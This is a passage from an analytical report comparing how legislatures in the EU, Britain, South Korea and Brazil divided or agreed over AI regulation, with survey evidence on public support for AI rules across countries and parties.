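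ECR Group's *Nudifier ban adopted, but AI Omnibus falls short on simplification* criticizes the deal for giving companies little relief and risking more power for the Commission, so the ECR members who abstained were not trying to keep the Act as it was. The Greens and The Left, by contrast, argued that there had been no need to reopen the Act at all, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Most Greens still voted for the deal, while most of The Left voted against it.

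The vote therefore doesn't rank the groups by how much regulation they wanted. A Left member who wanted stricter rules and a Patriot who wanted looser ones could both refuse to support the same compromise. The Patriots' motion to reject the deal won 135 votes. They and ESN had only 112 members between them, so at least 23 votes came from elsewhere.

### National interests and a second possible majority

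Only 7 of the 73 French members who voted on the final omnibus supported it, compared with 66 of 90 Germans. This is partly because France elects many Patriots, but *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that French members of Renew and the Socialists also largely abstained, against the majority of their groups.

German interests helped shape the deal. An earlier round of talks failed in April, partly over whether manufacturing and medical devices should follow their own safety rules instead of the AI Act. The EPP wanted this change and Germany supported it, according to CADE's *EU legislators fail to agree on delay to AI Act*. The final law removed overlapping rules for machinery.

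The EPP could also have looked for allies on the right. Together with the ECR, the Patriots and ESN, it had 377 of the 718 seats filled in June, a majority. It had used that majority in November 2025 to weaken companies' sustainability duties, by 382 votes to 249 (Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025)). In *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Greens accused the EPP of using the same allies to hold up the April talks on AI.

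In the end, the EPP passed the AI omnibus with the center, its usual partner. According to EUmatrix, which tracks the Parliament's votes, the EPP and S&D together defeated the Patriots in 56.6 percent of votes, while the EPP sided with the Patriots against S&D in 14.7 percent. The EPP's choice of partner may therefore have more to do with how the Parliament works than with AI.

The vote on the convention was much more partisan. The convention commits its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The Council of Europe, which drew it up, is a human rights organization separate from the EU. All the groups from The Left to the EPP supported the convention almost unanimously. No Patriot or ESN member voted for it, and most of the ECR abstained.

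Two weeks later, nearly every member of those right-wing groups voted for the omnibus negotiating position. Their opposition to the convention fits an older dispute over how much power international institutions should have, although the votes alone can't show each member's reasons.

Centrists also disagree among themselves. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and some members of the European Parliament wanted it back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member who compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) found broad support the same month for cooperating with the United States and China on AI risks, but not for any one approach to rules at home.

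### British parties in and out of government

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak, the British Conservative prime minister, hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. Sunak also set up the AI Safety Institute to test models, but he did not want to rush into new laws. His government left most oversight to existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance.

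Labour promised to go further, and the parties' programs for the July 2024 election differed in emphasis:

| Party | Main position on AI in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Labour | Binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models |
| Conservatives | More than £1.5 billion for large computing clusters, and research into safe use |
| Liberal Democrats | One framework of rules across all sectors |
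| Greens | Precautionary rules, coordinated with Europe, and protection for artists' work |
| Reform UK | No detailed policy |

Labour, a party of the left, promised stricter AI rules in opposition but put growth first in government. It won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, so it could have passed an AI law without any other party, but it had not introduced one by the end of 2025. In January 2025, it published a plan to build data centers and spread the use of AI. The next month, it declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, as did the United States, and renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

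The Conservatives moved in the other direction on copyright. In 2022, their government proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted work without permission, but later dropped the idea. When Labour considered a similar exception that let artists opt out, Conservatives and Liberal Democrats in the House of Lords helped defeat the government several times in 2025, voting to require companies to disclose which works they had used. Labour's majority in the Commons removed the requirement. Both large parties were friendlier to AI companies in power than in opposition, so their positions in this dispute seem to have depended more on whether they were in government than on ideology.

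Support for binding safety rules also crosses party lines. By December 2025, more than 100 members of both houses of Parliament had backed the advocacy group ControlAI's campaign for rules on the most powerful AI systems. They included Des Browne, a former Labour defense secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. Most of the supporters had little power over the government's program, so their support is better evidence of agreement between individuals than between party leaders.

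Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, has fought harder over online speech than over AI. In July 2025 it promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect children and remove illegal content. Labour's technology secretary responded by accusing Nigel Farage, Reform's leader, of being on the side of predators. The Act also covers some chatbots, so this dispute could lead the parties to take opposite positions on AI even if they never debate advanced models.

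### South Korean agreement in the middle of a crisis

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The law, which combined 19 earlier bills, supports the AI industry and requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or hiring. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026.

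The parties were otherwise in deep conflict. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law on December 3, and the Assembly had impeached him 11 days later. On December 27, the day after the AI vote, the opposition also impeached the acting president, and nearly all members of Yoon's People Power Party refused to take part.

Yoon's party held 108 of the Assembly's 300 seats. Even if every member outside the party voted for the AI Basic Act, at least 68 members of Yoon's party must have voted for it too. General hostility between the parties was therefore not enough to divide them on AI.

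The same Assembly split over AI textbooks, also on December 26. Yoon's government wanted schools to adopt them as official textbooks, but the opposition Democratic Party passed a bill, largely along party lines, that reduced them to supplementary material. The textbooks were a project of Yoon's government and directly affected teachers and parents. But leaders of both parties agreed that South Korea should become one of the world's top three AI powers, and both main candidates in the 2025 presidential election proposed investing about 100 trillion won in AI.

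### How did online speech enter Brazil's AI bill?

Brazil's bill 2338 resembles the EU's AI Act. It would ban some uses of AI, set requirements for high-risk systems and give rights to people affected by AI. It would also make AI companies pay for copyrighted work. Rodrigo Pacheco, the centrist president of the Senate, introduced it in 2023. Eduardo Gomes, a senator from the right-wing Liberal Party of former president Jair Bolsonaro, wrote the version that the Senate passed in December 2024.

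Despite Gomes's role, others on the right opposed an earlier draft of the bill because it classed the algorithms that choose what people see on social media as high-risk. Bolsonaro's allies objected that this could let the government censor speech. Senators removed these algorithms from the high-risk list before the vote, and the bill then passed without a major fight.

The objection came from a conflict that was already highly partisan. In 2023, right-wing legislators and technology companies stopped a bill against online disinformation that the left-wing government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva supported. In 2024, a Supreme Court judge blocked the social network X for more than a month after it refused to obey court orders, and Bolsonaro's supporters condemned the block as censorship. The AI bill became part of this dispute once it covered social media, much as some American bills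 became part of disputes over policing or insurance.

A party gap can't be calculated for the Senate's decision because senators used a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares a bill passed without recording individual votes. Like the US Senate's 99–1 vote on preemption, such a vote can hide disagreement. The bill then went to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, where it needed a new coalition.

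### What do voters in different countries want?

The public may be less divided than these legislatures. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. The overall average was 5.28, and country averages ranged only from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Differences between these country averages account for less than 3 percent of the variation in answers.

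Among otherwise similar people, those with high education scored 0.66 points higher than those with low education, and those with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher than those with low incomes. Seeing AI as a high risk also predicted more support for regulation, but left–right ideology did not.

In a conjoint experiment, each participant also chose one proposal from each of nine invented pairs. The proposals differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. The researchers had predicted that people on the left would prefer government rules more strongly than people on the right, but the difference was modest.

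The study does not measure party. Its ideology score comes from three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. A voter who supports the welfare state but opposes immigration, like many supporters of the radical right, could therefore count as left-wing or centrist. The survey could miss a division between populist parties and the rest, the one that appeared in the European Parliament's vote on the convention.

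The sample has weaknesses too. About 39 percent of participants failed a demanding attention check, though leaving them out hardly changed the results of the choice experiment. Few people with little education took part in India, South Africa and Britain, so the researchers gave some of them more than 16 times the average weight. The findings on education are therefore less certain than the large sample suggests.

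*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) comes closer to measuring party support. The paper refers to European data but covers only Germany, using a telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over from June 2023, before the AI Act became law. Ninety percent wanted legal requirements for AI. The share was 94 percent among people who intended to vote for parties on the left, 88 percent among those who intended to vote for parties on the right, and 84 percent among everyone else, including nonvoters.

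The researchers analyzed the answers with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which answers help to predict others directly. The probability of any combination of answers is then:

**P(all answers) = product of P(each answer | the answers with arrows leading to it)**

In the model, fear that AI will become uncontrollable affected support for legal requirements mainly through people's views on whether the EU's existing rules were strict enough. Among people who found the rules too lax, 93 percent wanted legal requirements, compared with 73 percent of those who found them too strict.

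The model directly linked voting intention to support for legal requirements among people who saw AI as a risk, but not among those who saw it as an opportunity. This link can't prove that party loyalty changes anyone's opinion of AI, because the researchers did not let the model test whether opinions about AI affect voting intention. The model also combined all right-wing parties, which would hide any difference between center-right voters and supporters of the radical right.

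Cremaschi and colleagues report that voting intention accounts for 13.4 percent of the variation in support, which seems too high. By the paper's definition, which also underlies the party gap formula, voting intention could explain at most about 3 percent if support ranges from 84 to 94 percent across parties. Party therefore seems to have mattered about as little in Germany in 2023 as in most American polls on general questions about AI.

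### Which national differences matter?

Countries with two large parties don't always divide over AI. South Korea has two dominant parties and passed its AI law almost unanimously. The European Parliament has many parties, yet they split into two blocs over the convention. A two-party system may still make a division last longer, because voters who dislike one party's position have only one realistic alternative.

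The need for allies better explains what the laws contain. The EPP could not pass the omnibus alone. In South Korea, the Democratic Party and its allies could pass bills in 2024 but lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, so an AI law was safer with support from both sides. Such bargaining tends to produce moderate texts. But Labour had a large majority and did not pass a law that its opponents would have hated, so a party that can act alone won't necessarily do so.

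Having domestic companies to defend can also bring parties together. South Korea's chipmakers and technology groups gave both of its main parties a reason to promote AI, and Germany's manufacturers had influence well beyond one party. This also fits French, German and Italian resistance to binding rules in 2023, but it explains the 2026 omnibus less well. France is home to the AI developer Mistral, yet most French members abstained on a deal that gave companies more time. The United States has the largest AI companies, but its politicians still disagree about how to treat them.

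Trust in regulators is a weaker explanation. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who trusted their government were no more likely to want AI regulated, although they were more likely to prefer government rules to companies' own. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology companies, yet their Senate passed one of the more demanding bills outside Europe. Americans preferred safety to innovation almost as strongly as Germans and the British, but their federal government put innovation first. Differences in public opinion therefore can't explain much of the difference in policy.

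American politics can influence other governments without dividing their parties. Britain's Labour government moved closer to the Trump administration by refusing to sign the Paris declaration and turning from "safety" to "security". The Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the AI Act, according to Pisonero Hernández, but members from the center cast most of the votes to reopen it. After Democrats won the November midterms, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that there was new interest in Brussels in a global AI deal.

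In Brazil, American pressure did favor one side. In July 2025, President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of Bolsonaro and what he called censorship of American social media companies. Lula's supporters could now present regulation of technology companies as a defense of national sovereignty, while Bolsonaro's allies had the U.S. government's support in opposing it. If the AI bill again covered social media, Brazil's parties would have more reason to divide over it than they had in 2024.
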